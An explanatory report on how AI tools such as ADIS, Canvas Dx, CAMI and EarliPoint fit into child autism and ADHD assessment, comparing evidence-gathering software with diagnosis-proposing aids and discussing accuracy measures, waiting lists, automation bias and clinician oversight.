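# Human oversight of AI diagnostic labels and decision support in child developmental assessment

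## How developmental diagnoses are made and where AI enters

Developmental assessment evaluates a child's communication, movement, learning, attention and social behaviour to find delay or a developmental condition. These conditions include autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), intellectual disability, language disorders and specific learning disorders such as dyslexia. Clinicians diagnose most of them by watching the child and asking how the child has developed. Software now does parts of this work, and some products output a diagnostic label. A diagnostic label is a named category, such as "positive for autism", that a clinician or a program assigns to a child. Most research on these products concerns autism, and the results may not hold for ADHD or language disorders, which involve different behaviours, instruments and usual ages at assessment.

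### From first concern to diagnosis

Usually a parent, a nursery worker or a family doctor notices the first sign, such as a two-year-old who does not turn when called or who has stopped using words they once had. Sometimes a screening questionnaire detects it instead. Carr's *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays* describes a mother who took her son to every check-up but learned only at a playgroup, from a form that took less than 20 minutes, that he was behind on walking and far behind on speech. Twenty-five years ago, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended using such forms at regular check-ups. In the 2024 federal survey, just over 36% of US parents of young children said they had filled one out in the past year. Some may have forgotten, or never knew what the form was for, so the true rate is probably higher.

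A screening test separates children who need a closer look from those who probably do not. Many false alarms are acceptable because the worst that follows is an evaluation the child did not need. A diagnosis has greater consequences because it goes on the record and is the basis for treatment and services. Claims about AI often blur this difference, but a tool that is good enough for screening may be far from good enough for diagnosis.

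After a worrying screening result or a stated concern, the child enters a referral pathway, which leads from the first concern to evaluation, diagnosis and services. In the United States, this pathway nearly always runs through a specialist centre. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) report in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* that less than 1% of autism evaluations take place in primary care. In England, two kinds of service assess children for autism: child and adolescent mental health services, and community paediatric services.

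The evaluation starts with a history of the child's health, milestones and behaviour at home and elsewhere. The clinician then asks the parents about each feature of the suspected condition and watches the child. In the Missouri clinics that Sohl and colleagues studied, specially trained primary care doctors completed the history, the interview and an unstructured observation in a first visit of about 45 minutes.

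Specialist teams often add standard instruments, which take longer. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is a structured parent interview lasting two to two and a half hours. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Second Edition (ADOS-2), an examiner sets up play and conversation that give the child chances to point, share, pretend or take turns, then scores what the child does. This takes 60 to 90 minutes or more, in person. Both instruments require formal training and regular practice to keep scoring consistent, and clinicians often get the best results by using both on the same child. Together they take three or four hours, not including writing the report. Cognoa, a company that sells an AI alternative, sponsored the study and has an interest in stressing the burden, but nobody seriously disputes that these instruments are slow.

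The clinician makes the diagnosis by weighing the scores, alongside the other evidence, against written criteria, most often those of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, fifth edition (DSM-5). For autism, the manual requires difficulty in three areas of social communication: back-and-forth interaction, nonverbal communication, and relationships. It also requires at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sensation. The signs must go back to early childhood and significantly impair daily life, and intellectual disability or general delay must not explain them better. A very anxious child, or one with a language disorder, can score high on an observation schedule and still not meet these criteria.

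### Why no blood test settles the matter

Oleribe (2025), in *Leveraging and Harnessing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the lack of reliable biomarkers (measurable biological signs of a condition) and the overlap of symptoms between conditions as main obstacles to diagnosis. Researchers have linked hundreds of genes to autism, but the diagnostic criteria concern behaviour and its consequences, and a gene variant does not show how a child copes at nursery. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), which covers England, inattention and social difficulty occur to varying degrees across the population. A diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent they are and how far they affect functioning, none of which a scan measures.

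There are partial exceptions. A blood test can identify fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, and a hearing test can show that a toddler who doesn't speak is deaf. But only some children with fragile X are autistic, so a clinician still has to look at the child's behaviour.

The diagnostic categories also change. In 2013, DSM-5 merged several diagnoses, including Asperger syndrome, into autism spectrum disorder, as Straight Arrow News' *Are more children developing autism, or are doctors diagnosing it differently?* recounts. All this affects how researchers can test diagnostic software. They have no laboratory result to compare against, so they score a tool's output against a reference standard, the diagnosis that clinicians (usually experts) gave the same child, though even experts are sometimes unsure.

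### How many children, and how long they wait

The CDC, the US public health agency, found that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds (3.2%) in 16 communities had an identified autism spectrum disorder in 2022, but warns that these communities do not necessarily represent the whole country. The review *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* gives the 2020 figure as 1 in 36 and notes that researchers widely attribute the rise to greater awareness, broader criteria and better access to assessment. It puts the worldwide share at 1–2%. ADHD is more common, with 11.4% of Americans aged 3 to 17 having a diagnosis in 2022, according to a figure Oleribe cites.

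Clinicians can diagnose autism at 18 to 24 months, but most children wait much longer. Epocrates' *CDC reports on prevalence, early identification of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) gives a median age of 47 months at the earliest known diagnosis. *Pediatric autism identification in primary care from 2013 to 2023* (2026) found that families first learned of the diagnosis when the child was 5.3 years old on average, with no improvement over the decade. Part of the gap comes from how the figures were calculated. The CDC figure covers eight-year-olds, so it excludes children diagnosed later, and a few late diagnoses raise an average more than a median.

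Part of the delay is the wait for a first appointment. At Missouri's specialist autism centres, the median wait for children under five rose from 143 days in the 2022 fiscal year to 217 in 2023. For older children, it rose from 221 days to 306.

England's queue is longer, with 294,792 people having an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026). That count is too low because one large provider sent no data that month; NHS England (2026) counted 310,794 in May. Under national guidelines, an assessment should start within three months of referral. Children and young people waited more than 18 months on average, according to Tamar Valley Times' *Patients with suspected autism referral in Devon wait more than two years*.

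The national total mixes adults with children and leaves out community paediatric services, whose records do not clearly identify autism assessments, according to NHS England's *Autism Statistics, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). In July 2026, 80,000 children had waited more than a year for those services, according to LBC's *One in four children face year-long waits for NHS treatment*. They made up 45.2% of the children on the services' lists for any reason, up from 18.6% in February 2024. In Wales, the government wants 80% of children to have a neurodevelopmental assessment within 26 weeks of referral. The figure for March 2026 was 24.1%, according to Evans, in *Health board worst in Wales for children’s neurodevelopment waiting lists*.

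### What a label opens, and what a wrong one costs

Families put up with these waits because a lot depends on the diagnosis. The English review calls diagnosis the "primary gateway" to support, and criticises this because much of that support could come earlier. In the United States, health insurers generally pay for intensive behavioural therapy for autism only once the child has a formal diagnosis. But public early-intervention programmes for American children under three can start from a measured delay alone, and schools decide for themselves who qualifies for special education, so a medical diagnosis helps a family's case but doesn't guarantee that the child will qualify.

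An autistic child who receives a negative label loses time, and this may be worse than staying on a waiting list because the family has reason to stop seeking a diagnosis. Sohl and colleagues point to new evidence that treatment can work less well when it begins at 27 months rather than at 18 months. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Jeanette Stingone, PhD, highlights the importance of early intervention for academic outcomes* (2026) reports that early services improve later school performance among children with developmental disabilities in general.

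A wrong positive label can lead to the wrong treatment and hide another condition or a cause in the child's surroundings, according to the English review. If a toddler speaks late because of undetected hearing loss, an autism label may delay the hearing test. Storey's *Generation of children risk being damaged by over-diagnosis of autism and ADHD* also reports the review's concern that a label can "close doors" by leading young people to believe that they cannot do certain things.

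It is hard to say which error is now more common. Qazinform's *England urged to rethink mental health, ADHD and autism support* reports that recorded autism among English children aged 6 to 11 rose from 0.24% in 2000 to 4.58% in 2025. Storey cites a population estimate of 1.2% for ages 5 to 19. The gap could mean that clinicians now diagnose too freely, or that the estimate is out of date. The review did not find enough evidence to conclude that overdiagnosis is happening at scale, though it said the balance of risk is shifting that way. The UK government responded by promising help before and without a diagnosis, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government pledges earlier support to tackle mental health crises*. If that happens, children's support will depend less on the label, and both kinds of error will do them less harm.

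### Four measures of accuracy

Researchers describe the two kinds of error with four percentages. In a hypothetical example, doctors refer 100 children to a clinic, where a tool labels each child. By the reference standard, 40 of the children are autistic and 60 are not.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's label is positive | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Tool's label is negative | 4 | 48 | 52 |
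| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic children whom the tool labels positive, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-autistic children whom it labels negative, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Both are calculated from children already known to be autistic or not, but a family in the clinic has only the label and wants to know how far to trust it. Positive predictive value is the share of positive labels that are right, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative labels that are right, here 48 of 52, or about 92%.

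The predictive values depend heavily on how common autism is among the children tested, so values from a specialist clinic are a poor guide to how the tool would do in the general population. Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on 1,000 children from the general population, of whom 32 are autistic. It would correctly label about 29 of them positive, but also about 194 of the other 968, so only 13% of its positive labels would be right. That would be tolerable in a screener, since a full evaluation follows, but not in a tool that makes the diagnosis itself.

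Some tools withhold a label when a case is too uncertain and return "indeterminate" or "borderline" instead, which is called abstention. Developers often calculate the four percentages only for the children who received a label, so a tool can look very accurate while leaving many families without an answer.

### What software can do in an assessment

The possible roles for software range from clerical help to making a diagnosis that no clinician reviews. At the clerical end, a program records or summarises information, for instance by transcribing the parent interview and drafting the history. At the next level, it flags risk, for instance by scoring a questionnaire and recommending an evaluation. A program can also mark evidence. Oleribe describes systems that analyse video and sound for unusual gaze, facial expression, intonation and speech patterns. A clinician could use the output to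 find the half-minute of a home video worth watching again. In all three roles, the software can serve as decision support, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them.

Further along the scale, the software proposes a diagnosis. Regulators have authorised a few products of this type as diagnosis aids, which clinicians may use only as an adjunct to their own evaluation. One is Canvas Dx, the device in the Missouri study. Its algorithm combines answers from a caregiver, answers from the clinician and the scores that trained human analysts give to two home videos, and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate". The far end of the scale is autonomous diagnosis, where the software's diagnosis takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case.

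The steps are harder to tell apart in a clinic than on paper. A doctor with ten minutes left will read a risk score of 97% much like a diagnosis. A summary that includes every autistic-looking moment and omits the rest leads the reader toward a label, even if it doesn't name one. Where a product belongs on the scale therefore depends partly on how people use its output.

### Where the views part

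Some people want software only to gather and mark evidence, so that the clinician forms both the first opinion and the last. Others would let it propose a diagnosis if a qualified clinician then confirms it, which means deciding independently whether to accept, change or reject the label. The most permissive view is that software could settle some cases alone, presumably the clearest, and leave clinicians more time for the rest. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how often the labels are right, how many children get one at all, and whether clinicians catch the wrong ones or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Two practical questions are what a clinician must do for a confirmation to be more than a signature, and where the child goes next. Regulators and professional bodies also limit what any of these systems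 may do, and someone has to answer to the family when a label is wrong.

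## The case for AI that gathers evidence and leaves the diagnosis to clinicians

Under the most cautious view of AI in developmental assessment, software may collect and mark evidence but not name a condition. A program could pull every remark about play out of a 90-page file, but not output "autism". Strict supporters of this view would also rule out a risk score such as "82% likely to be autistic".

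The argument starts from the fact that the same behaviour can have several explanations. A girl who avoids a doctor's eyes may be autistic, shy or short-sighted. She may also come from a culture that considers eye contact rude, an example from *Utility of lay and clinical narratives for transparent autism diagnosis* (Leroy, Nimbarte and colleagues, 2026). The meaning of a behaviour also depends on the child's age. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses norms by which solitary play is ordinary until about 42 months and echoing other people's words until about 30. A clinician who can't tell which explanation is right can ask the grandmother, order a hearing test or visit the nursery, but software working from a fixed recording can't.

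Most autism software classifies children only as autistic or not autistic. The clinician has to work out what explains the child's behaviour, and a correct negative result is little help if the explanation is hearing loss or a frightening home.

An early label can also affect a child's identity, according to the English review that Storey describes. *England review calls for tougher rules on private assessments* (2026) reports that children diagnosed with autism or ADHD before 17 are about four times as likely to be out of education, work and training between 16 and 24. This doesn't show that the label causes the difference, because the difficulties behind the diagnosis also make school and work harder. Even if it doesn't, a label can follow a child for decades, so someone who has met the child should choose it.

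An AI's label can also anchor clinicians, meaning that the first answer they see influences their later judgement. A clinician who reads "positive for autism" before meeting a boy will notice that he lines up his cars and may miss that he looked round to share a joke. Overruling the label also takes more work than accepting it.

### What autistic people and parents object to

In *Support Preferences and Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)*, Sulek, Robertson and colleagues (2024) found no earlier research on the views of people affected by decision support in autism services.

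For *Technology matters*, Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 young people aged 13 to 18 and six parents of autistic children. Some of the parents were autistic themselves. The participants discussed a tool that the team was developing. It would analyse five minutes of a parent talking about their child and rate the parent's warmth and negativity, which help to predict the child's later mental health. To prompt discussion, the team read out science fiction stories about the tool, including one in which a young mother has to disclose her childhood risk score to apply for a job.

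The parents feared bias against neurodivergent parents, who may communicate differently, and doubted that five minutes of speech could capture family life. Both groups worried that a prediction would become self-fulfilling, and the young people thought parents might treat the child differently. One parent wanted AI to be no more than "a helper for grunt work". The parents also suggested uses for AI, such as speeding up the first stages of an assessment or pulling together diagnostic information, which are close to what the cautious view allows.

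The parents didn't idealise clinicians, who had given them very different information about their children's diagnoses. Many of the young people thought that the tool would be better than nothing. A discussion among eighteen people about software that doesn't diagnose autism is limited evidence, but they raised the objections we would expect from this view.

The advocacy blog Autism Answers Back goes further in *AI Turns Toddlers' Voices Into Autism Risk Scores*, which attacks a Korean study of more than 1,200 children. Parents called their child's name, clapped, and handed over a doll and a cup while an app recorded, and the software then sorted the children into low, moderate and high risk. The blogger objects that toddlers can't consent, that parents become unpaid data collectors, that autistic people had no part in the design, and that faster classification doesn't bring better support.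 Most of these objections apply equally to software that only gathers evidence, because it still turns a toddler's play into data.

### How ADIS gets from sentences to a diagnosis

In practice, tools that mark evidence easily become tools that assign labels, as with the Autism Diagnostic Identification Software (ADIS) from the University of Arizona. ADIS grew out of work on public health statistics. CDC reviewers tracked autism by reading the records of four- and eight-year-olds in 11 states by hand, and *Automated Extraction of Diagnostic Criteria From Electronic Health Records* (Leroy, Gu and colleagues, 2018) aimed to extract the relevant behaviours automatically. Missed children and false alarms partly cancel out in a population count, but in a clinic each error affects an individual child.

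*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. A clinician enters text, such as years of notes from different doctors. The program splits it into sentences and runs each one through BioBERT, a language model trained on medical writing. For each sentence, the model calculates the probability that the behaviour meets each of the seven DSM-5 criteria for autism. Criteria A1 to A3 cover social communication, and B1 to B4 cover restricted and repetitive behaviour. When a probability is high enough, the program labels the sentence with that criterion and underlines it in colour.

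In the developers' example, the sentence "He does not interact much with other children" is labeled A1, the criterion for back-and-forth interaction. A clinician might choose A3, the criterion for relationships, or no criterion if the boy joined the nursery last week.

The clinician sets the minimum probability by moving a slider between lenient and strict. A lenient setting might accept 30% and a strict one might require 70%, but the screen doesn't show the numbers.

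Up to this point ADIS is a highlighter. Then it counts. If the marked sentences cover all three A criteria and at least two of the four B criteria, the program suggests a diagnosis of autism, and it puts the suggestion above the evidence. Suppose that a boy's record has one relevant sentence for each of five criteria, with these probabilities:

| Criterion | Probability | Lenient (30%) | Strict (70%) |
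|---|---|---|---|
| A1, back-and-forth interaction | 90% | Marked | Marked |
| A2, nonverbal communication | 80% | Marked | Marked |
| A3, relationships | 40% | Marked | Not marked |
| B1, repetitive movement or speech | 85% | Marked | Marked |
| B4, reactions to sensation | 75% | Marked | Marked |
| Suggested diagnosis | | Autism | Not autism |

The slider has changed the suggestion without any change in the boy. Leroy and colleagues write that ADIS supports clinicians and doesn't produce a standalone diagnosis, but that is true only in that a clinician reads the diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

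The count also leaves out the DSM-5 requirements that take the most judgement: early onset, impairment in daily life and the lack of a better explanation.

ADIS is much better at sorting whole records than at marking sentences. Leroy, Bisht and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for autism detection using clinical notes*, trained and tested its model on the records of 800 children, some from a university health system and some from the CDC's surveillance programme. The model was right for 69% of the criteria it attached to sentences, and it found only 54% of the criteria that human reviewers had marked. Yet for whole cases, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 98%.

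Repetition explains most of the difference, because one good example is enough to meet a criterion. If a record describes the same difficulty in three sentences, and the model has a 54% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.46³, if the misses are independent). But one wrongly marked sentence can also supply a missing criterion. For the surveillance records, the "correct" diagnosis came from a reviewer who applied the same criteria to the same text and never met the child, so high accuracy there means only that the model agreed with that reviewer.

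The same study does contain good evidence for marking behaviours rather than going straight to a label. The team also trained a black-box version, which learned only from each child's overall diagnosis and gave no reasons. It did worse, with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and it treated "In special preschool since age 3" as a sign of autism. A clinician can dismiss a mistake like that in seconds if the program displays it. But marking behaviours did not make the model reliable on records from new sources. A version trained only on the health system's records found 92% of the autistic children in test records from that system, but 67% in the surveillance records.

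Deleting the suggested diagnosis and the count would be easy and would remove the most obvious anchor. In a small experiment, trainees got all four decisions wrong when ADIS suggested the wrong answer. But the experiment did not test underlining alone, so it is unclear whether the suggestion or the underlining misled them. Underlining only the features associated with autism can also lead a reader toward that label, and some of the clinicians who tried ADIS asked for it to mark features not associated with autism as well.

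### A table of evidence from home video

The video tool that Li and colleagues built records evidence both for and against a developmental concern. A parent films three to six minutes of free play on a phone. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses the video without the child's age and produces a table of events, each with a start time, an end time and a description of what is visible. The model may record a failure to respond only if an adult did something that called for a response, such as saying the child's name, and the table must name that action. It also records typical behaviour, such as pointing to share something, in separate rows as counter-evidence. A second model then receives the table and the child's age, but not the video. It can lower the confidence of a row if the behaviour is common at that age, but it can't delete the row.

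Li and colleagues stopped using the model to assign labels because its labels were unstable. When they reran the same 43 clips with the same settings, between 16% and 37% changed label, depending on the set-up. They also cite a study of parent–child videos in which a model agreed with experts much more about what happened than about how to judge it. Probably the best technical argument for the cautious view is that current models are better at describing what happens in a video than at judging it.

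AI systems still record behavior imperfectly. In three of the 12 clips of autistic children, the model wrote an almost empty table every time. A clinician with only that table would see a child with no signs of autism. Leaving out the label doesn't prevent this kind of error, and the clinician can correct it only by watching the video or meeting the child.

The tool also uses the table to sort the child into low, intermediate or high risk. A fixed formula gives each type of behaviour a weight and adds up the weights. Each weight is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the behaviour is among autistic children than among others. One clear repetitive movement, such as hand-flapping, has a weight of 1.838, or a ratio of about 6.3, which is enough by itself to pass the high-risk threshold of 1.8. The formula doesn't subtract anything for counter-evidence,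 though a friendly overture can stop the second model from adding a row for lack of social interest. Li and colleagues intend the result for triage while a family waits. That is a reasonable use, but for a parent, a "high risk" result based on one repetitive movement is very close to a diagnostic label.

### Scores, risk flags and other conditions

Some tools output a measurement. In the Computerised Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI), a child spends a minute copying the dance-like movements of a figure on a screen. The software scores the copying from 0, for no imitation, to 1, for the standard of a trained researcher. Santra, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Computerised Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI) for identifying autism-specific difficulties*, tested it on 183 children aged 7 to 13. If one picks an autistic child and a neurotypical child at random, the autistic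 child will have the lower score about 80% of the time. Against a child with ADHD the figure is about 70%. (The study calls these figures true positive rates, but they are areas under a curve and don't give the share of autistic children whom the test catches.)

A low score can have several causes, so the clinician still has to find out why a particular child copies badly. Neurotypical boys averaged 0.46 and neurotypical girls 0.62, and neurotypical children with weaker attention or motor skills also copied less well.

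Descriptions of the tool outside the journal are not always as cautious. In 6abc's *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026), a doctoral student on the project says the team uses the score to see whether a child is on the spectrum. René Vidal, a professor on the project, describes it more modestly, as a possible automated part of the complete diagnosis. *Computerized Assessment of Motor Imitation for Distinguishing Autism in Video (CAMI-2DNet)* (2025) describes a newer version that needs only ordinary video. Its developers used data from 82 autistic and 103 neurotypical children, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers develop new video-based AI tool for autism assessment*. There was no separate group with ADHD, although clinics also have to distinguish children with ADHD from autistic children.

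Other models search existing health records. *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models* describes one that uses patterns of care in a baby's first year. When babies were 30 days old, it could flag 45.5% of those who turned out to be autistic, with 90% specificity. If 32 of every 1,000 babies are autistic, it would flag about 15 of them, along with about 97 babies who aren't autistic. A flag is a reason to watch a child more closely, and staff still have to decide whether to call the family and what to say. The developers count it as an advantage that parents don't have to do anything, though this also means a baby could have a risk score before the parents have any concern.

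For ADHD, the best-known tools are computerised attention tests. A child presses a button when certain shapes appear and holds back for others, usually for 15 or 20 minutes. The software counts missed targets and wrong presses, measures how much reaction time varies, and compares the results with those of other children of the same age. Some versions also track how much the child moves. The clinician still has to establish whether the difficulties began before age 12 and appear both at home and at school, as DSM-5 requires, and whether poor sleep or anxiety would explain them.

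Questionnaire models for ADHD have done poorly. *Use of Machine Learning Models to Differentiate Neurodevelopment Conditions* reports one that used a child's sex, family history, early health and stressful life events. Its average accuracy was 57% for ADHD and 62% for autism, compared with 50% for guessing. Sex was the strongest predictor of both conditions. The predictions of a model like this partly reflect that clinicians diagnose more boys, which doesn't help girls they have overlooked.

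The argument against AI labels is weaker for cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by early damage to the brain. Healthy babies of about three to five months make small, continual movements of the neck, trunk and limbs, and the absence of these movements is a strong early warning of the condition. Trained assessors look for the movements on video. Automated systems track the baby's joints and output a risk score or a class such as "movements absent", and a doctor then examines the baby and usually orders a brain scan. Culture and family history hardly affect how the movements look, and the scan provides a check that autism assessment lacks.

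### Drafting the report

Language models can also draft the assessment report, which sets out the child's history, the test results, the conclusion and the recommendations. The psychologist supplies notes and scores, the model writes the text under the usual headings, and the psychologist corrects and signs it. In the ADIS study, a few participants reported already using ChatGPT to summarise a case or find the key evidence.

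For *What parents want in an autism diagnostic report*, Wilson and Gunn (2022) interviewed 30 parents in north-east England whose child had recently been diagnosed with autism. The parents wanted a detailed, balanced and sensitively written report that was clearly structured and described what happened in the assessment. A language model can help with structure, but balance is harder to delegate because it depends on knowing the child.

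The model may also invent details. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* lists this risk alongside bias and weak security in cloud services. A false detail such as "he lined up his toys" would be hard to spot in a fluent draft three weeks after the appointment. Summaries can also leave out important information. When Leroy and colleagues had a model write one-sentence summaries of groups of behaviour descriptions, experts found them only moderately representative. The model was small (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters), and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

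A model that has the scores and the history can also draft the report's conclusion. To keep the diagnosis a human decision, the psychologist would have to reach it first and give it to the model along with the notes.

### The waiting-list objection

The main objection is that this approach leaves children waiting for a diagnosis. Specialists are scarce. In 2021, fewer than 70% of US posts in developmental and behavioural paediatrics were filled, according to Leroy and colleagues, and the average American paediatrician sees about 70 patients a week. A general paediatrician given a table of evidence without a label may well refer the child to a specialist, as they would have done anyway. The child is then not at risk of a wrong label from software, but goes undiagnosed for seven months in Missouri and often for more than a year in England.

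Gathering evidence in advance can speed up the specialist's work. Families could record behaviour while they wait, and software could sort the records before the first appointment. Lay descriptions seem good enough for this. In the study by Leroy and colleagues, two experts rated them about as useful for diagnosis as clinicians' descriptions, although the writers were answering questions built around the DSM-5 criteria and many were friends, not parents. Software could also help to decide who is seen first. According to Gulf News' *Eye-tracking technology helps identify children who may need specialist assessment*, researchers in Dubai intend their two- to three-minute eye-tracking test for this purpose and leave the diagnosis to a specialist. But neither the ADIS study nor the home-video study measured waiting times, so the hoped-for saving of months is still unproven. Parents in Firth and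 colleagues' workshops also warned that some families might slant their answers to get help sooner.

A stronger reply is that a general paediatrician who can't reach a diagnosis from good evidence is poorly placed to notice when a proposed diagnosis is wrong, and one who can reach it has less need of the proposal. On this view, the way to shorten the queue is to train more generalists to diagnose. This argument is a little too simple, since doctors rely every day on laboratory results they couldn't produce themselves. But a blood test adds a fact the doctor can't see, while most autism software works from behaviour the doctor could observe or ask about.

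Supporters can also argue that help should not depend on a diagnosis. Qazinform reports that England's review recommends offering support according to need before, during and after assessment, a model it calls "needs-led plus diagnosis". The review also recommends that services review their waiting lists, put the most complex cases first and direct some people to help at school or with sleep and anxiety. Foster (2026) notes in *Proof of need* that some people read the interim findings as proof that families game the system to get support. In a statement published by the Science Media Centre, the charity Autistica rejected that reading and said the real problem was how long people wait for help. Faster labels won't stop people from seeking a diagnosis if it is the main way to get support.

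But earlier support has to be the right support. *The Wrong Supports Are Worse than no Support* reports interviews with 16 autistic adults, ten of them parents, about help for infants before any diagnosis. They wanted a range of options that fit each family's needs, and they warned that the wrong support is worse than none.

This last reply depends on where the child lives. The UK government has accepted the principle of support without a diagnosis but still has to deliver it. In the United States, a three-year-old whose insurer won't pay for intensive therapy without a formal diagnosis still needs someone qualified to make one, however good the gathered evidence is.

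## The case for AI that proposes a diagnosis for a clinician to confirm

One option for that three-year-old is to have software propose a diagnosis and a local doctor decide whether it is right. The companies that sell diagnosis aids favor this approach, as do some of the doctors who use them.

Proponents' argument starts with the shortage of specialists. Sohl and colleagues cite estimates that the United States has one developmental-behavioural paediatrician and 14 child and adolescent psychiatrists for every 100,000 children. General paediatricians and family doctors are far more numerous and already see these children. In The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns* (2021), Sharief Taraman, now chief executive of Cognoa, said that paediatricians could diagnose "a good portion of children with autism" if they had the right tools. CHOC, a children's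 hospital in California, paraphrases a leader of the Canvas Dx trial as saying that specialists would then have more time for children with complex presentations.

Unlike a table of evidence, a label may also give a hesitant doctor the confidence to decide instead of referring the child. Kristin Sohl, who led the Missouri study, makes roughly this case for rural doctors in KBIA's *AI tool could help expedite rural childhood autism diagnoses*, though she also says the tool can't yet reliably replace a clinician.

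Once a doctor signs the diagnosis, a family can ask its insurer to pay for therapy. Catalight's *Collaboration Connects Early Autism Diagnosis with High-Quality, Outcomes-Driven Care* (2026) announces a partnership that would use such diagnoses to start therapy sooner. A primary care doctor would use Canvas Dx to diagnose a child "in days", and Catalight, a network of therapy providers, would start care within ten working days. The partners say diagnosis alone can otherwise take 12 to 24 months. These figures come from a press release by two organisations that benefit from the arrangement.

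Supporters accept that some of the AI's diagnoses will be wrong, but they expect the clinician to catch the errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned similarly when it authorised Canvas Dx, an autism diagnosis aid, in June 2021. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* reproduces the decision. To limit the harm from false positives, the FDA relied on the device's labelling to remind clinicians to consider how the child presents and to apply the DSM-5 criteria. It added that children wrongly treated for autism "may still receive some benefit", since someone was already concerned about their development. That is less reassuring when the child's delay has another cause.

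The FDA also considered a usability test. In a simulation, primary care doctors looked at each possible result and explained what they would do if it contradicted their own impression of the child. All of them understood that the device was only an aid. This is evidence that doctors know how they are supposed to use the device, but the test didn't measure whether they would spot a wrong label on a real child.

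### How Canvas Dx reaches a label

A doctor first prescribes the device. A parent then downloads an app, answers 18 or 21 multiple-choice questions, depending on the child's age, and uploads two home videos. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers 28 or 33 questions about the child's speech, gestures, social interaction, play, sensory responses and repetitive movements. The doctor answers 13 to 15 questions after observing the child. In the Missouri study, parents took just under seven minutes on average to answer their questions, and doctors took just over six.

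The analyst doesn't see the parent's or the doctor's answers, and the doctor answers without seeing the analyst's. This keeps one person's impression from influencing the others'.

The software combines the answers with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The first might be whether the child responds to their name and, if the answer is "rarely", the next might be whether the child points to show things to people. Each route through the tree ends in a number. One small tree makes many mistakes, so the training process adds more trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. To score a child, the software adds up the numbers from all the trees. For a hypothetical girl, the first tree might give 4.0, the second might add 0.6 because the analyst saw little pointing, and the third might subtract 0.3 because her mother reports pretend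 play.

The software compares the final score, which lies between 1 and 6, with two cut-offs. A score above the upper cut-off produces "positive for autism", a score below the lower cut-off produces "negative for autism", and a score between them produces "indeterminate". The developer chooses the cut-offs, and moving them changes how many children get a label and how many labels are wrong.

The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it's hard to see why a particular child got a particular label. The version in the Missouri study gave the doctor the result, the parent's answers, the doctor's own answers and the videos, but no explanation. Newer versions add a report that matches the child's behaviours to the DSM-5 criteria. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, asked clinicians at a children's hospital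 in Washington, DC, about the tool's summary. Of the four who replied, three found it useful and one strongly disagreed.

The FDA warns that the device's results may be unreliable for some children whom the original trial excluded, including those with known deafness or blindness, epilepsy, fragile X syndrome or a history of neglect. Some of these conditions can explain behaviour that looks autistic. A child may have hearing loss that hasn't been diagnosed, so it makes sense to test the child's hearing before prescribing the device.

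### Human input is not human oversight

The analysts who review the videos don't check the diagnosis, though a family told that trained experts review them might assume they do. Each analyst needs at least a master's degree and five years of work with autistic children, and must recertify every year. The FDA notes that the manufacturer trains and certifies them. But their job is to turn a video into answers that the algorithm can use. The algorithm's result then goes to the doctor's portal, and the analysts can't accept, change or reject it, even if one of them suspects that the child in the video can't hear well.

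Oversight requires someone who knows the child, sees the proposed label and has the power to reject it. With Canvas Dx, only the doctor meets all three conditions, no matter how many people supplied information earlier.

The doctor's own answers are one of the three inputs, so the label depends partly on the doctor's judgment. If a doctor leans toward autism after the first visit and answers the questions with that in mind, the score may rise, and a positive label will partly repeat the doctor's opinion. The parent's and analyst's answers limit this effect but don't remove it. A doctor who treats the label as fully independent evidence will count the same observations twice.

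### How EarliPoint turns eye movements into a score

EarliPoint, a test from EarliTec Diagnostics, uses almost no human judgement as input. The child watches age-appropriate videos of social scenes on a screen. An operator starts and monitors the session from a separate device. The test is based on the idea that autistic children, on average, look at different parts of a social scene than other children do.

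An eye tracker shines near-infrared light at the child's eyes and records where the child is looking 120 times a second, to within half a degree, or about half a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. A session of about 15 minutes can produce roughly 100,000 measurements. Software compares them with a model of how other children watched the screen and calculates a score, usually between −30 and +30.

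According to the FDA documents in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, a score of 0 or below is "consistent with autism" and a score above 3 is "not consistent with autism". Scores in between are "borderline", and the clinician should assess the child further. The software also produces three indices, for social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability, which estimate how the child would do on standard tests such as the ADOS-2.

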